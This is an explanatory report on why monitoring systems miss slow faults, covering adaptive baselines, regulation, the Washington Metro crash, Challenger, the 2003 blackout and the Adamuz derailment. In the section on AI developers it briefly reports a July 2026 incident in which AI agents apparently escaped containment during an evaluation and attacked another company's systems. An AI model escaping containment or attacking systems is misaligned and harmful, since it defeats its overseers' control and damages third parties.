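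These experiments show that adaptive baselines absorb long disturbances, but none of them followed a slow mechanical fault for months in a working plant. For predicting how a baseline would respond to a bearing that wears out over a year, the arithmetic is still a better guide than the experiments.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to keep a frozen copy of the original baseline and compare readings with both it and the adaptive one. The adaptive baseline catches sudden changes, while the frozen one shows the total drift. The frozen baseline also brings back the false alarms that made engineers abandon fixed baselines, so it needs a wider limit. With a limit of 6 in the worked example, it would raise an alarm after 300 samples instead of 150, whereas the adaptive baseline alone would never raise one.

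Some adaptive systems already keep more than one model. The digital-twin review describes a live model and an idle one, which lets engineers validate an update, but this preserves the original reference only if someone freezes a copy. In *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026), the software replaces its model after it detects a drift, then recalibrates the drift detector on new data. Prediction improved a great deal in the tests, but the recalibrated detector measures change from the machine's new state, which includes any fault the update absorbed.

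**A cap on total drift.** Engineers can instead limit how far the baseline may move in total. If the cap is C and the alarm sounds when a reading is k above the baseline, a steady upward drift must trigger the alarm by the time it reaches C + k. With a cap of 5 and the usual limit of 3, that happens at a drift of 8, after 400 samples. The warning lamp in the petrol engine works on this principle. Harmless ageing also uses up the allowance, so someone eventually has to inspect the machine and reset the baseline. If they reset it without a proper inspection, they accept any fault as normal, just as the software would have done without a cap, and this can become the normalisation of deviance that Vaughan described.

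**Cumulative-sum tests** look for a small gap that persists. The test adds up the amount by which each gap exceeds an allowance d, and never lets the total fall below zero:

C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + g_t − d).

With d = 0.5 and an alarm at a total of 5, the drift in the worked example triggers the alarm after 56 samples, even with the moving baseline and no noise. On a healthy machine with independent, normally distributed noise, the test gives a false alarm roughly once in 900 samples, slightly less often than the simple limit of 3. It can still miss a drift slower than dλ, or 0.005 per sample, because such a drift never opens a gap larger than the allowance. The test is also sensitive to small harmless changes, and it gives more false alarms if the noise in successive readings is correlated.

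A running average can do a similar job. *Large Multistream Data Analytics for Monitoring and Diagnostics in Manufacturing Systems* (2018) uses an exponentially weighted average as its test statistic because it is more sensitive to small changes than a single reading. The same formula hid the drift in the worked example because the monitor used it as the baseline. Comparing the average with a fixed value exposes the drift.

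Updating the monitor only on normal data could keep it from learning a fault, but this requires a way to decide which data are normal. The method in *Nonlinear Principal Component Analysis with Random Bernoulli Features for Process Monitoring* (2025) relies on the monitor's own classification, so a new sample can trigger an update only if the monitor has classified it as normal. In the worked example, such a rule would keep the alarm on after a sudden jump, because the baseline would stop moving towards the fault.

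The rule is less effective against a slow drift. Without noise, a drift below 0.03 per sample never crosses the limit, so the monitor accepts every reading and the rule has no effect. With noise, the monitor discards the highest readings and learns from the rest, so its baseline falls further behind the drift. This lowers the largest drift that can go undetected to about 0.014 per sample. The rule also means that a harmless jump leaves the alarm on until someone intervenes. Shi and colleagues' guard avoids this by allowing a refit after at most 24 skipped hours, but a fault that outlasts the pause can then enter the baseline.

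Updating a detector only on data known to be normal helps only some of the time. Mao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Normal-Only Updates Are Not Enough*, using detectors that learn to compress and rebuild normal data and give a high anomaly score to readings they rebuild badly. They compared updated detectors with frozen ones across 180 combinations of dataset, training settings and random seed. Updating clearly improved on the frozen detector in 27 combinations when the detector selected its own update data by score, and in 90 when the researchers used the datasets' labels to admit only normal data.

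In the other 90, even the labelled data gave no clear improvement, and some detectors got worse. The updates improved how well the detectors rebuilt normal data in all 180 cases, as intended. But detection depends on how faults score relative to normal readings, which training on normal data does not control, and the updated detectors may also have become better at rebuilding faults. The even split is an imprecise estimate because the 180 cases came from only nine groups of datasets. The 95 per cent interval for the share with no improvement under either rule is 19 to 81 per cent.

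Outside a benchmark, data doesn't come labelled as normal or faulty. A person would have to inspect the equipment to label it, since relying on the monitor's own scores would repeat its mistakes. According to Wang and Rachev, the delay between detecting a drift and installing a corrected model is usually hours to weeks. During that time the plant must tolerate false alarms or switch the monitor off. *Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026) recommends suspending anomaly decisions until the software has retrained on the new normal conditions. This stops the false alarms but leaves the plant unmonitored just after something has changed.

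### Telling a fault from a new operating condition

Monitoring software can also check what caused a change before it updates its model. In *Learning, fast and slow* (2025), statistical limits on the model's errors determine when the model needs attention. The software then checks whether the plant's inputs match a known operating region. If they don't, the model may just lack data on the new conditions. If they do and the errors are still large, the plant itself has probably changed, which is a reason to inspect it.

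*Distributed dynamic modeling and monitoring for large-scale industrial processes under closed-loop control* (2018) separates the level of the readings from how they change over time. After a normal change of operating point, the static index stayed in alarm while the dynamic one returned to normal. After a real fault, both stayed in alarm. This distinction is useful for a plant under automatic control, but it might fail for a slow fault. If the controllers compensate smoothly, the dynamics may look normal throughout, and the fault will resemble a new operating point.

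Old operating conditions can return, so a monitor also needs to retain information about them. *Monitoring multimode processes* (2020) found that when ordinary PCA learned a new mode of operation, it overwrote what it had learned about earlier ones. In one simulation, the false-alarm rate then exceeded 90 per cent. The paper's remedy preserves the important features of earlier modes, while *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2025) adds new normal patterns to an initial set. Both methods reduce the need to relearn a familiar season each year. However, a fault stored as a normal pattern may also be retained, so these methods make it more important to check new patterns before storing them.

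### Rules on systems that change after release

Regulators face a similar problem, because a system they approve may behave differently a year later. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical devices with AI describe future changes in a "predetermined change control plan". The agency published draft guidance on these plans in April 2023 and the final version in December 2024, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024). The current version dates from August 2025.

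The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended modifications, set out the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and assess their impact. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without new submissions. Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025) notes that the guidance also explains which changes still need one.

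A plan like this could limit a drifting baseline if it covered the total change as well as the change from each update. Suppose a manufacturer may install any update that changes a monitor's sensitivity by less than 1 per cent. Fifty updates that each reduce it by 0.9 per cent would all pass, but together they would remove more than a third of the original sensitivity. Testing every version against the one that the FDA first reviewed would prevent this, as a frozen reference would.

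Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act sets more general rules on robustness for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk (European Commission, *Article 15*). If such a system continues to learn after release, its developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence its future inputs, which the Act calls feedback loops. Developers may achieve robustness through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans.

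The wording of Article 15 of the EU AI Act fits some adaptive monitors better than others. A monitor that learns only from readings it has classified as normal has a feedback loop, because its output determines its next training data. A plain moving average learns from every reading, whatever the monitor concludes, so it can absorb a fault without one. It is also unclear whether a missed fault counts as a "biased" output. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in Article 15 more broadly.

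Developers have time to work this out, since these duties do not apply yet. Cooley reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products.

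Under Articles 2 and 3 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus takes machinery, where a slow fault may injure someone, out of the full high-risk regime. It requires the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules, which should apply by 2 August 2028. The regulation's recitals also narrow the term "safety component", which helps to determine whether a system is high-risk. The provider must intend the system to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety, so software intended solely to optimise performance does not qualify. A company that sells a vibration monitor only for scheduling maintenance efficiently might therefore avoid these duties, even if its customers come to rely on the monitor to warn them before a machine breaks apart.

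## Ignored alarms in the 2009 Washington Metro collision and research on normalised deviance

The Washington Metro's automatic train control applied fixed rules to current sensor readings and ignored earlier ones, so it was not adaptive. On 22 June 2009 it let one train run into the back of another near Fort Totten station, killing nine people and sending 52 to hospital. In the years before the accident, the people around the system had come to treat its warnings as routine, much as a monitor that updates its baseline eventually classifies a slowly developing fault as normal.

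### How an occupied track looked empty

A track circuit detects trains by sending a coded signal through the rails from a transmitter at one end of a section of track to a receiver at the other. If the signal is strong enough, the receiver energises a relay, and the control system treats the section as empty. A train's wheels and axles connect the two rails and divert the signal, so the relay de-energises and the system treats the section as occupied. Most faults are therefore safe. If the transmitter loses power or a cable breaks, no signal arrives and the section appears occupied, which delays trains but doesn't cause a collision.

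The dangerous fault occurs when a signal reaches the receiver by a route other than the rails. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, found this fault at Fort Totten. According to its report, *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), the transmitter's power transistors produced bursts of unwanted oscillation. These travelled through the metal racks in the station's equipment room to the receiver, which could not distinguish them from the signal in the rails. As a result, the relay stayed energised while a train stood in the section.

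The system sent speed commands only to trains it detected, and a train that received none had to stop. Most trains entered the 738-foot faulty section fast enough to coast into the next one, where the system detected them again. Train 214 was moving more slowly, at about 25 mph where the system allowed 45. Its driver distrusted the automation's station stops and was driving by hand, against the Metro's rules. He was close behind another train, so losing his speed command did not seem odd to him. His train stopped with its whole length inside the faulty section.

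Train 112 was following in automatic mode. At 4:56:41 pm its speed command dropped from 55 mph to zero because of the train ahead. Thirty-nine seconds later, the command returned to 55 mph because the system no longer detected train 214, and train 112 accelerated. Its driver had just announced a train in front, and she probably assumed that it had moved on. Part of train 214 came into view from about 1,180 feet and the whole of it from 470 feet, which a train at 55 mph covers in under six seconds. She applied the emergency brake too late. The NTSB cites the 1993 complacency experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues to explain why a driver might trust the system for so long.

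### Five days of missed trains

The circuit had missed almost every train since 17 June. Early that morning, a crew had finished replacing the part that connected the transmitter to the rails, and had to raise the transmitter's power from 30 to 55 per cent to make the relay work. This was an ordinary adjustment, but at 55 per cent the stray signal from a hidden fault was strong enough to keep the relay energised when a train was present. In later tests, the circuit detected trains properly at both 30 and 60 per cent.

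The crew noticed that the circuit was "bobbing", the staff's word for flickering between empty and occupied with no train present. They changed a circuit card, watched two trains pass, and told the maintenance desk that the circuit seemed to be detecting trains but was still bobbing. Recorded data show that it failed to detect the first of those trains. The desk opened a work order at 6:50 am. Other technicians, who came for a quarterly inspection, also saw the bobbing. They didn't know about the work order, and they didn't report the bobbing because it stopped while they were working.

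Nobody acted on the work order before the collision. Managers reviewed only faults that had an incident ticket, and this one had none. Over the same days, maintenance staff completed 48 other work orders, mostly for problems that prevented controllers from setting routes. The circuit had bobbed intermittently since December 2007, and an earlier work order for it had stayed open for almost seven months. The installation crew's supervisor told investigators that "the mentality now is move trains", even though technicians should shut down a faulty circuit.

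Software in the control centre raised about 5,000 alarms a week for circuits that appeared occupied when they should have been empty and about 3,000 for the reverse, or nearly 50 an hour in total. Roughly 100 of the Metro's 3,000 circuits caused most of these alarms. Spending two minutes checking each one would have taken 267 hours a week, which is full-time work for more than six people.

The Metro classed these track-circuit alarms as minor, so the software acknowledged and deleted any that controllers left alone for 60 seconds. A coloured symbol remained on the track display, but only until the circuit seemed to recover. The software also removed more than 1,000 "ghost trains" a week, which were images of trains that did not exist, created mainly by bobbing circuits. If all of a train's track sections had appeared empty for 30 seconds, the software deleted the train without raising an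 alarm, so a real train that the circuits had stopped detecting could also vanish from the display.

It is therefore a little unfair to say that the controllers ignored the alarms, because the Metro had already decided that nobody needed to respond, and the NTSB found it unclear how controllers were supposed to respond. Classing the alarms as minor made some sense for false occupancies, which only delay trains, but a false vacancy can cause a collision. A bobbing circuit set off both kinds of alarm, and the Metro treated both as a nuisance.

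### The near-collisions at Rosslyn

The same failure had occurred on the Metro four years earlier. On 7 June 2005, a train stopped in the tunnel near Rosslyn station, in a section of track that failed to detect it. The driver of the second train saw it and braked by hand, stopping about 50 feet short. When the first train left, the second moved into the same section and also went undetected. The driver of the third train stopped about 20 feet short of it.

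An engineer learned of this an hour and a half later, when he overheard someone mention emergency braking. He and his colleagues immediately restricted traffic through the section. They found no definite cause, so they had every component replaced. In 2009, investigators tested the old modules and found the same kind of oscillation as at Fort Totten. The surviving data showed that the Rosslyn circuit had intermittently failed to detect trains since at least October 1988.

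The engineers discovered that a track circuit could detect a train at either end of the circuit but miss one in the middle. To test a circuit, technicians lay a conductor called a shunt across the rails to imitate an axle. An instruction from 1982 required one shunt, near the transmitter. A bulletin issued 12 days after the Rosslyn incident added a second in the middle. Another bulletin, in 2006, required three for circuits that combined parts from two particular manufacturers, as the one at Fort Totten did. After the collision, the Fort Totten circuit reliably detected a shunt near the transmitter but not one in the middle, so it would have passed the 1982 test but failed the newer ones.

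None of the technicians the NTSB interviewed knew the enhanced procedure, although they had worked for the Metro for an average of 15 years. The installation crew's leader said she had chosen to test at three points and that the circuit had passed, but the recorded data were too erratic to confirm this. The standard form had boxes for only two positions, and a new instruction requiring three was still a draft. The Metro kept staff acknowledgement sheets for only two years, so nobody could establish who had received the bulletins.

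The engineers had also written software to find cases where a track circuit had missed a train. It flagged any circuit that became empty less than three seconds after the next one became occupied, since even a short train could not clear a section that quickly. They ran it weekly for about a year, then handed it to the maintenance department and recommended running it monthly. Managers later said that staff had kept using it, but a superintendent found no records of this.

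A monthly check could have missed a fault that lasted five days, but it should have caught the fault in another circuit at Fort Totten, which kept failing to detect trains from December 2007 until August 2009 despite repeated repairs. Technicians took that circuit out of service in January 2008, so they had not come to accept every detection failure as normal. But they returned it to service after a repair that had not worked.

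### Vaughan's account of the Challenger disaster

Vaughan developed the idea of normalisation of deviance to explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing seven astronauts. Hot gas had escaped through the O-rings, rubber seals between the segments of a booster rocket. Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023) recount in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* that engineers had found erosion of the main O-rings on 14 of the previous 24 missions. NASA classed the seals as parts whose failure would probably destroy the shuttle or kill someone. This classification formally constrained launches, but managers repeatedly waived the constraint because earlier missions had succeeded. One manager said afterwards that the erosion was "no longer considered an anomaly" once NASA had come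 to expect it.

On the evening before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, the booster's manufacturer, argued for a delay because the forecast temperature was about −1 °C. They lacked the data to show whether the seals worked below 12 °C, and managers did not accept this gap as a reason to wait. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, describe this as a reversal of the burden of proof, in which engineers who had once needed to show that a launch was safe now needed to show that it was unsafe.

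Vaughan argued in 1996 that each decision to accept some damage set a new baseline for the next, so slightly worse erosion looked like a small step from what NASA had already approved. The managers were experienced, followed procedure and believed that the launch was safe. Vaughan contrasts this with the "amoral calculator" theory, in which managers weigh safety against schedule and knowingly take the risk.

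The managers' mistake was partly statistical. If each launch has a probability *p* of disaster, the chance of 24 successes in a row is (1 − p)²⁴. With a one-in-20 risk per launch, this is 29 per cent, so 24 safe flights would not be surprising. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, they rule out only risks above about 12 per cent per flight. Even that limit assumes that the next launch resembles the earlier ones, and the Challenger launch was unusually cold.

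The same thing seems to have happened before NASA lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003. Insulating foam had come off the fuel tank on at least 30 earlier missions, and months before the accident NASA downgraded the problem from an in-flight anomaly to an "action item". Sedlar and colleagues also cite a 2013 study which found that reports of anomalies had declined before each shuttle disaster. The study attributes the decline to staff no longer regarding some problems as anomalies, though reports could also have declined because engineers had fixed some problems.

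Vaughan's account fits the Metro's bobbing circuits well, because the flickering was mostly harmless for years and came to seem ordinary. It fits the forgotten test less well, because nobody had made sure that the technicians who used one shunt knew about the higher standard, so they had not gradually accepted a lower one.

### Rasmussen's drift towards a boundary

In 1997, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen proposed a more general model in which work takes place between three boundaries. The organisation runs out of money if work crosses the first, staff have more work than they can manage if it crosses the second, and accidents happen if it crosses the third. Managers cut costs to stay away from the first boundary, and staff save effort to stay away from the second. Both pressures move the work towards the third.

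People can easily see what a shortcut saves but may have little idea how close it brings them to an accident. Testing a track circuit at one point instead of three saves effort every time, and on a healthy circuit it gives the same result. Sedlar and colleagues cite Rasmussen's warning that people mistake reliability for safety and assume something is good enough because it has worked so far.

In Rasmussen's model, work can drift simply because people keep the variations that save money or effort and drop the others. Nobody has to see a warning and reinterpret it, as they do in Vaughan's account. The accounts therefore suggest different remedies. A group that has reinterpreted a warning may need an outsider to question its judgement, while people who receive no warning need some way to see how much safety margin remains.

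### A review of 33 studies

Sedlar and colleagues searched four databases in 2021 for research on normalised deviance in high-risk industries. They found 147 papers and kept 33. Fourteen were about healthcare, nine about energy and process industries, three about rail and two about aviation. Firefighting and food processing had one each, and three covered industry in general. The first author coded the relevant passages, and the team grouped the codes into seven factors:

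- normalisation of risk
- production pressure
- the design of procedures and workplaces
- leadership
- culture
- a lack of negative consequences
- the response to early warnings

The papers contain many examples of these factors. Some clinicians disconnect monitors before a patient has fully woken from anaesthesia so that they can prepare for the next operation sooner. Experienced pilots report getting used to the risks of bad weather. On some railway journeys, drivers see only cautionary signals, so the warnings lose much of their value. New safety equipment can also encourage shortcuts because people feel protected by it.

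The factors varied in frequency between industries. Of the 14 healthcare papers, 11 reported production pressure but only 3 reported normalisation of risk, which appeared in 8 of the 9 papers on energy and process industries. Sedlar and colleagues suggest that medicine's emphasis on blaming individuals may keep the problem hidden. They also point out that speed means something different in a hospital, where a delay can itself harm a patient.

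The evidence behind these findings is weak. Twenty-one of the 33 papers relied on secondary data, and seven of the rest were case studies. The team did not formally assess the quality of the papers, since the usual tools do not suit conceptual articles. It also could not obtain the full text of another 20 candidate papers. It calls its model preliminary and untested. The review shows which factors researchers mention when they write about normalised deviance, but not how much any of them raises the risk of an accident.

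### Hindsight, selection and useful shortcuts

After a shuttle has exploded, eroded seals look like an obvious warning, and it is easy to forget the other anomalies engineers were tracking at the time. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, report that some proponents of normal accident theory dismissed an earlier account of gradual drift as useful only in hindsight. Normal accident theory holds that complex systems with tightly linked parts will inevitably have accidents.

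Scott Snook responded with the idea of "practical drift", in which local practice slowly moves away from written procedure as people make their work more efficient. This may do no harm for years, until an emergency forces unprepared groups to depend closely on one another. An inspector can look for this gap before anything goes wrong. At the Metro it was visible from 2005, when engineers wrote down a test that technicians did not adopt. But a large organisation has many such gaps, and Snook's idea doesn't help an inspector tell which are dangerous.

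Williams and Yampolskiy also describe a problem in adaptive controllers that resembles this drift. During long periods of steady operation, a controller may receive too little information to keep its model accurate, so the model's parameters wander. The controller seems to work well until it suddenly starts to oscillate. The oscillation supplies the missing information, which makes the controller stable again. An organisation without accidents also learns little about its safety margin, but its first clear information may come from a disaster.

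Hindsight would matter less if researchers also studied organisations that drifted without having a disaster. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 organisations drift from their procedures, and that 1 per cent have a disaster whether or not they drift. A researcher who investigated only the ten disasters would find drift in nine of them, even though drift had no effect on the risk.

The Metro's records include failures that did not end in a collision, which makes them unusually helpful. The Rosslyn circuit had missed trains intermittently for more than 16 years before the near-collisions. In late 2009, technicians tested 1,482 circuits and found that 82 had the oscillation that could mimic a valid signal. It was strong enough to need correction in only eight. These figures suggest that a dangerous fault can persist for a long time without an accident, which is also why people get used to it. They don't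 give the probability of an accident, since a collision also required a train to stop in the wrong place with another behind it.

Another difficulty is that many departures from procedure are useful. Some rules are out of date or too cautious. Sedlar and colleagues cite a paper on the oil and gas industry which found that shortcuts rarely cause serious safety problems and often help an organisation meet its targets. Clinicians sometimes skip a step to spare a patient unnecessary discomfort. Researchers who call every such change "deviance" assume that the original rule was right.

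A fairer test is whether anyone had evidence for the change besides the absence of accidents. NASA's waivers fail this test, because managers relied on past successes and lacked data on how the seals behaved in the cold. A hospital would pass if it dropped a precaution after a trial showed it was useless. The driver of train 214 is harder to judge. He broke a rule because he distrusted how the automation stopped trains at stations, and his slow speed helped to strand his train in the faulty section. But congestion could have slowed an automatic train just as much, and his distrust did not concern train detection.

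### Applying the idea to AI developers

Barkett and colleagues argue that companies developing advanced AI are prone to the same drift, however capable their systems become. They take four mechanisms from research on organisational failure and illustrate them with Challenger, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that involved MCAS.

| Mechanism | Example from the past | Claim about AI developers |
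|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | NASA's delayed launch schedule | Competition makes safety work look like an obstacle |
| False assurance from success | Shuttle flights that survived O-ring erosion | Companies treat good test results and uneventful releases as proof of safety |
| Structural secrecy | Reactor operators handled anomalies informally, so others never learned of them | Safety teams' concerns may not reach those who decide on releases |
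| Erosion of independent oversight | Boeing employees did much of the regulator's certification work | Companies write, run and enforce their own safety tests |

The paper's three cases were chosen because investigators had documented them exceptionally well. This is a sensible way to study how drift works, but as the paper acknowledges, the cases cannot show how often drift ends in failure, because all three ended in disaster or a serious accident.

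The paper's claims about AI go beyond its evidence. It describes a shift in the burden of proof at AI companies as "structurally identical" to the one at NASA, and supports this with four works. Three of them were published between 2014 and 2018, too early to document how companies now decide whether to release a model. The paper also cites a review by Sedlar and colleagues as consistent evidence of these dynamics in every sector examined. But the review's papers were selected because they discussed normalised deviance or risk, and most of them offered no new data.

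Some of the claims are easier to accept. Companies do set and run many of their own safety tests, which resembles Boeing's role in certifying the 737 MAX. This conflict of interest makes it easier for standards to slip, but does not show that they have. The paper also mentions a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped containment during an evaluation and attacked Hugging Face's systems. This would count as normalised deviance only if staff had seen similar behaviour earlier and come to accept it, and the paper gives no evidence that they had.

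It may also be unclear what AI companies are deviating from. NASA had classified its seals as critical years before the accident, whereas AI has few mature standards, so common practice tends to become the standard. Barkett and colleagues consider this a reason for greater concern, since people can't correct a problem they can't see. The lack of standards also makes the claim harder to test. They concede that resignations by safety researchers and revisions to safety policies are consistent with both drift and organisational learning. They add that AI developers are more aware of the risks than NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage.

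They propose telling drift from learning by coding successive versions of companies' safety policies and comparing the changes with the timing of competitors' releases and new safety findings. Policies that change in response to safety findings would suggest learning, while policies that loosen in response to competition would suggest drift. This test doesn't require a disaster, which answers part of the hindsight objection. But new models often bring competition and new safety information at the same time, so coders would need to judge each change without knowing what had prompted it. A written policy may also differ from practice, as the Metro's bulletins did.

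Barkett and colleagues also suggest that researchers analyse the testimony of former employees. People who resign over safety are more likely than their colleagues to believe that standards have fallen, so researchers would need to interview some employees who stayed as well.

The paper recommends, among other things, safety teams with the authority to halt a release, written responses to objections, anonymous incident reporting and independent evaluators. The Metro had versions of the first and last. Its chief safety officer lacked the resources and authority to deal with safety problems across the organisation, and the NTSB found that its outside overseer, the Tri-State Oversight Committee, was ineffective and lacked authority. An AI company could likewise appoint a safety team and hire an outside evaluator without giving either the power to delay a release.

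## Monitoring systems that raised no alarm in the 2003 blackout and the 2026 Adamuz derailment

In the North American blackout of 14 August 2003 and the train crash at Adamuz in southern Spain on 18 January 2026, the people who could have acted received no alarms, unlike the Washington Metro's controllers, who received thousands a week. Both monitoring systems applied fixed rules to new measurements and were not adaptive, so these cases show silent non-reporting in its simplest form, without a moving baseline or a changing division of work.

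A smoke detector can stay silent in a fire because its battery is flat, because its threshold is too high for the amount of smoke, or because it records the smoke without sounding a siren. Each fault needs a different fix. In 2003, the alarm software of an Ohio electricity company stopped working. At Adamuz, a track circuit apparently missed a broken rail, while a maintenance system recorded the evidence but alerted nobody.

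### How FirstEnergy lost its alarms

Computers in the control room of the power company FirstEnergy collected measurements from power lines and substations. An alarm program checked them and alerted the operators to important changes. The last valid alarm arrived at 2:14 pm, according to *August 14th Blackout*, the official investigation by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force. Shortly afterwards, the program stalled while processing an event, and new data piled up until it overflowed its reserved memory.

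General Electric, which supplied the software, later traced the stall to a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on the exact timing of two processes that share data. Suppose two processes each add one to a shared counter that stands at 7. The counter should reach 9, but if both processes read the 7 before either writes its result, both write 8 and one addition is lost. In FirstEnergy's system, two processes wrote to the same data structure at once and corrupted it, which sent the alarm program into an endless loop. Programmers can prevent this by locking the data while one process uses it, but a missing lock is hard to find by testing because it causes trouble only when two processes happen to use the data at the same moment. FirstEnergy had used the system since 1995.

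| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:14 pm | The last valid alarm arrives |
| 2:20–2:25 pm | Some terminals in substations fail, and the system automatically pages IT staff |
| 2:27 pm | A high-voltage line disconnects and reconnects without an alarm |
| 2:32 pm | AEP, a neighbouring electricity company, phones about that line |
| 2:41 pm | The main alarm server fails and a backup takes over |
| 2:54 pm | The backup fails |
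| 3:05 pm | The Harding-Chamberlin line disconnects, and the operators don't know |
| 3:08 pm | IT staff restart the main server, but the alarms stay frozen |
| About 3:46 pm | FirstEnergy and its neighbours have begun to realise that its grid is in danger |
| 4:06 pm | The loss of another line starts an uncontrolled cascade |

The alarm program was still stalled when it moved to the backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. The backup would have helped if the main server's hardware had broken. After the restart at 3:08, diagnostics showed every expected process running, so the IT staff believed they had solved the problem. They did not check with the control room that alarms were arriving.

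### Why screens without alarms looked normal

Operators can't watch every measurement on a large grid, so they rely on alarms to learn when a device such as a switch has changed state or a quantity such as a voltage has passed a limit. If there are no alarms, they infer that neither has happened. This is reasonable while the alarm program works, but once it stops, the alarm list stays empty whatever happens to the grid. An alarm system can include a warning of its own failure, but FirstEnergy's did not.

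Much of the system still worked. It collected valid measurements and sent them to neighbouring organisations, which therefore had better information about FirstEnergy's grid than its own operators did. The operators could have checked the measurement screens one by one, but they didn't know they needed to. While both servers were down, screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds could take up to 59 seconds to refresh. Paper charts on the wall kept scrolling, but the pens drew straight lines at the last valid values. The Task Force found no indication that anyone had noticed the flat lines.

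The operators also had clues from outside the control room. Four minutes after AEP's call, a substation technician reported that his terminal was dead. FirstEnergy's field staff and two regional grid organisations, PJM and the Midwest ISO (MISO), later provided more information. The operators discounted these reports because they conflicted with the outdated information on their screens. But when several people report trouble and the alarms show none, a broken alarm program is a more likely explanation than several mistaken callers.

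FirstEnergy's IT staff knew the servers had failed because the system had paged them automatically, but they did not tell the operators. For over an hour, nobody in the control room understood that the computers were not working properly.

MISO was responsible for reliability across the region, but its early-warning software was effectively out of service from 12:15 to 4:04 pm. The software estimates the state of the grid and tests what would happen if another line or power station failed. An analyst had switched off its automatic five-minute cycle to fix a problem and forgot to switch it back on before going to lunch. Staff found the mistake at about 2:40, but the software produced no valid result until 3:41 because it listed a disconnected line in southern Ohio as connected.

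### The time lost in the control room

At 3:05, just before the Harding-Chamberlin line disconnected, FirstEnergy's grid was still within its limits. Investigators simulated more than 800 possible failures from that point, and none would have overloaded a line or pushed a voltage out of range. After the line disconnected, two of those failures would have loaded other lines beyond their emergency ratings. Industry rules gave operators at most 30 minutes to make the grid secure again, but about 41 minutes passed before the people involved began to understand the danger.

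By then, the only way to avoid the blackout was to cut at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, about an eighth of FirstEnergy's total load, and even that may have been too late. The cascade left 50 million people without power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*.

Working alarms might not have prevented the blackout. FirstEnergy did not routinely analyse what would happen if it lost another line or power station, and investigators found no plan for losing its Perry nuclear plant, which was critical to the area's voltage. Operators who knew that a line was out might still not have known how little margin remained. FirstEnergy had also let trees grow into the path of its lines. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by the North American reliability organisation NERC, does not count the failed alarm processor as a cause and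 blames the decisions and inaction of people and organisations. This is a fair judgement of responsibility, but if the operators had learned at 2:14 that their alarms had stopped, they could have started checking the grid by hand 51 minutes before the first of these lines was lost.

### The broken rail at Adamuz

At 7:43 pm on 18 January 2026, a high-speed train operated by Iryo and travelling from Málaga to Madrid derailed near Adamuz station. Part of it blocked the neighbouring track and collided with an oncoming train, killing 46 people. Sur in English's *Adamuz accident investigators warn of risk of another tragedy due to unresolved safety flaws* describes a 21-page report by AITAT, Spain's accident investigation authority. AITAT sent the report to the judge in Montoro who is investigating the crash, but has not finished its own investigation.

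The track circuit at Adamuz, like those on the Washington Metro, treated a section as empty if enough of an electrical signal arrived through the rails. A broken rail should interrupt the signal, making the section appear occupied and stopping trains. According to AITAT, however, the current bypassed the break through the return and earthing connections.

At 9:47 pm the day before the crash, after a train had passed, the circuit's voltage fell 29 per cent, from 2.182 to 1.540 volts. This was still above the detection threshold, so the circuit did not detect the break. The voltage stayed at that level until the crash. The circuit on the neighbouring track showed no similar drop, so the investigators ruled out weather and other shared causes.

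A maintenance support system recorded the drop but sent no real-time alert. La Nueva España's *La CIAF apunta que la rotura del carril en Adamuz se produjo* (2026) quotes a July letter in which CIAF, AITAT's predecessor, explains that staff use this system for repairs and planned maintenance and that it is not an alarm tool. Someone who read the log at a fixed time each day would have had about a 22 in 24 chance of reading it between the drop and the accident. But they would also have had to recognise the drop as a sign of a possible broken rail, and by then many trains might have crossed it.

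The evidence is consistent with the rail having been broken for about 22 hours, during which 47 trains passed over it. Investigators rely on the voltage and on impact marks on the wheels of the Iryo train and several earlier trains. Fastenings can hold the ends of a broken rail in place at first, but each passing train may make the break worse. AITAT thinks detecting the break would "in all probability" have prevented the derailment.

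### What was known about the track circuits

OKDIARIO's *47 trenes circularon durante 22 horas por el carril ya roto de Adamuz* traces the problem to the construction of the Madrid–Seville line in the late 1980s. The original circuits could detect a break in the inner rail, but not reliably in the outer rail because of its cable connections. A 2018 test showed that the intended replacement would not meet the requirement for detecting breaks with the existing installation. The replacement still received final approval in March 2020, and Adif, the infrastructure manager, installed it in 2024.

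The contractor, Thales, described the limitation in its plan for the work. OKDIARIO's *El plan de la obra de Adamuz que validó Adif advertía de las "limitaciones"* quotes a warning that detection depends on the signal having no unwanted alternative path. The project's risk documents rated the hazard "catastrophic" in severity and "intolerable" overall. But detecting breaks was not one of the project's requirements, so the hazard register eventually listed the risk as cancelled. The risk remained on the railway, and AITAT found no evidence that anyone had managed it across the whole system.

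Adif considered inspections and track tests sufficient. These can find a crack before a rail breaks, but a rail can also break between inspections or from a defect that an inspection missed.

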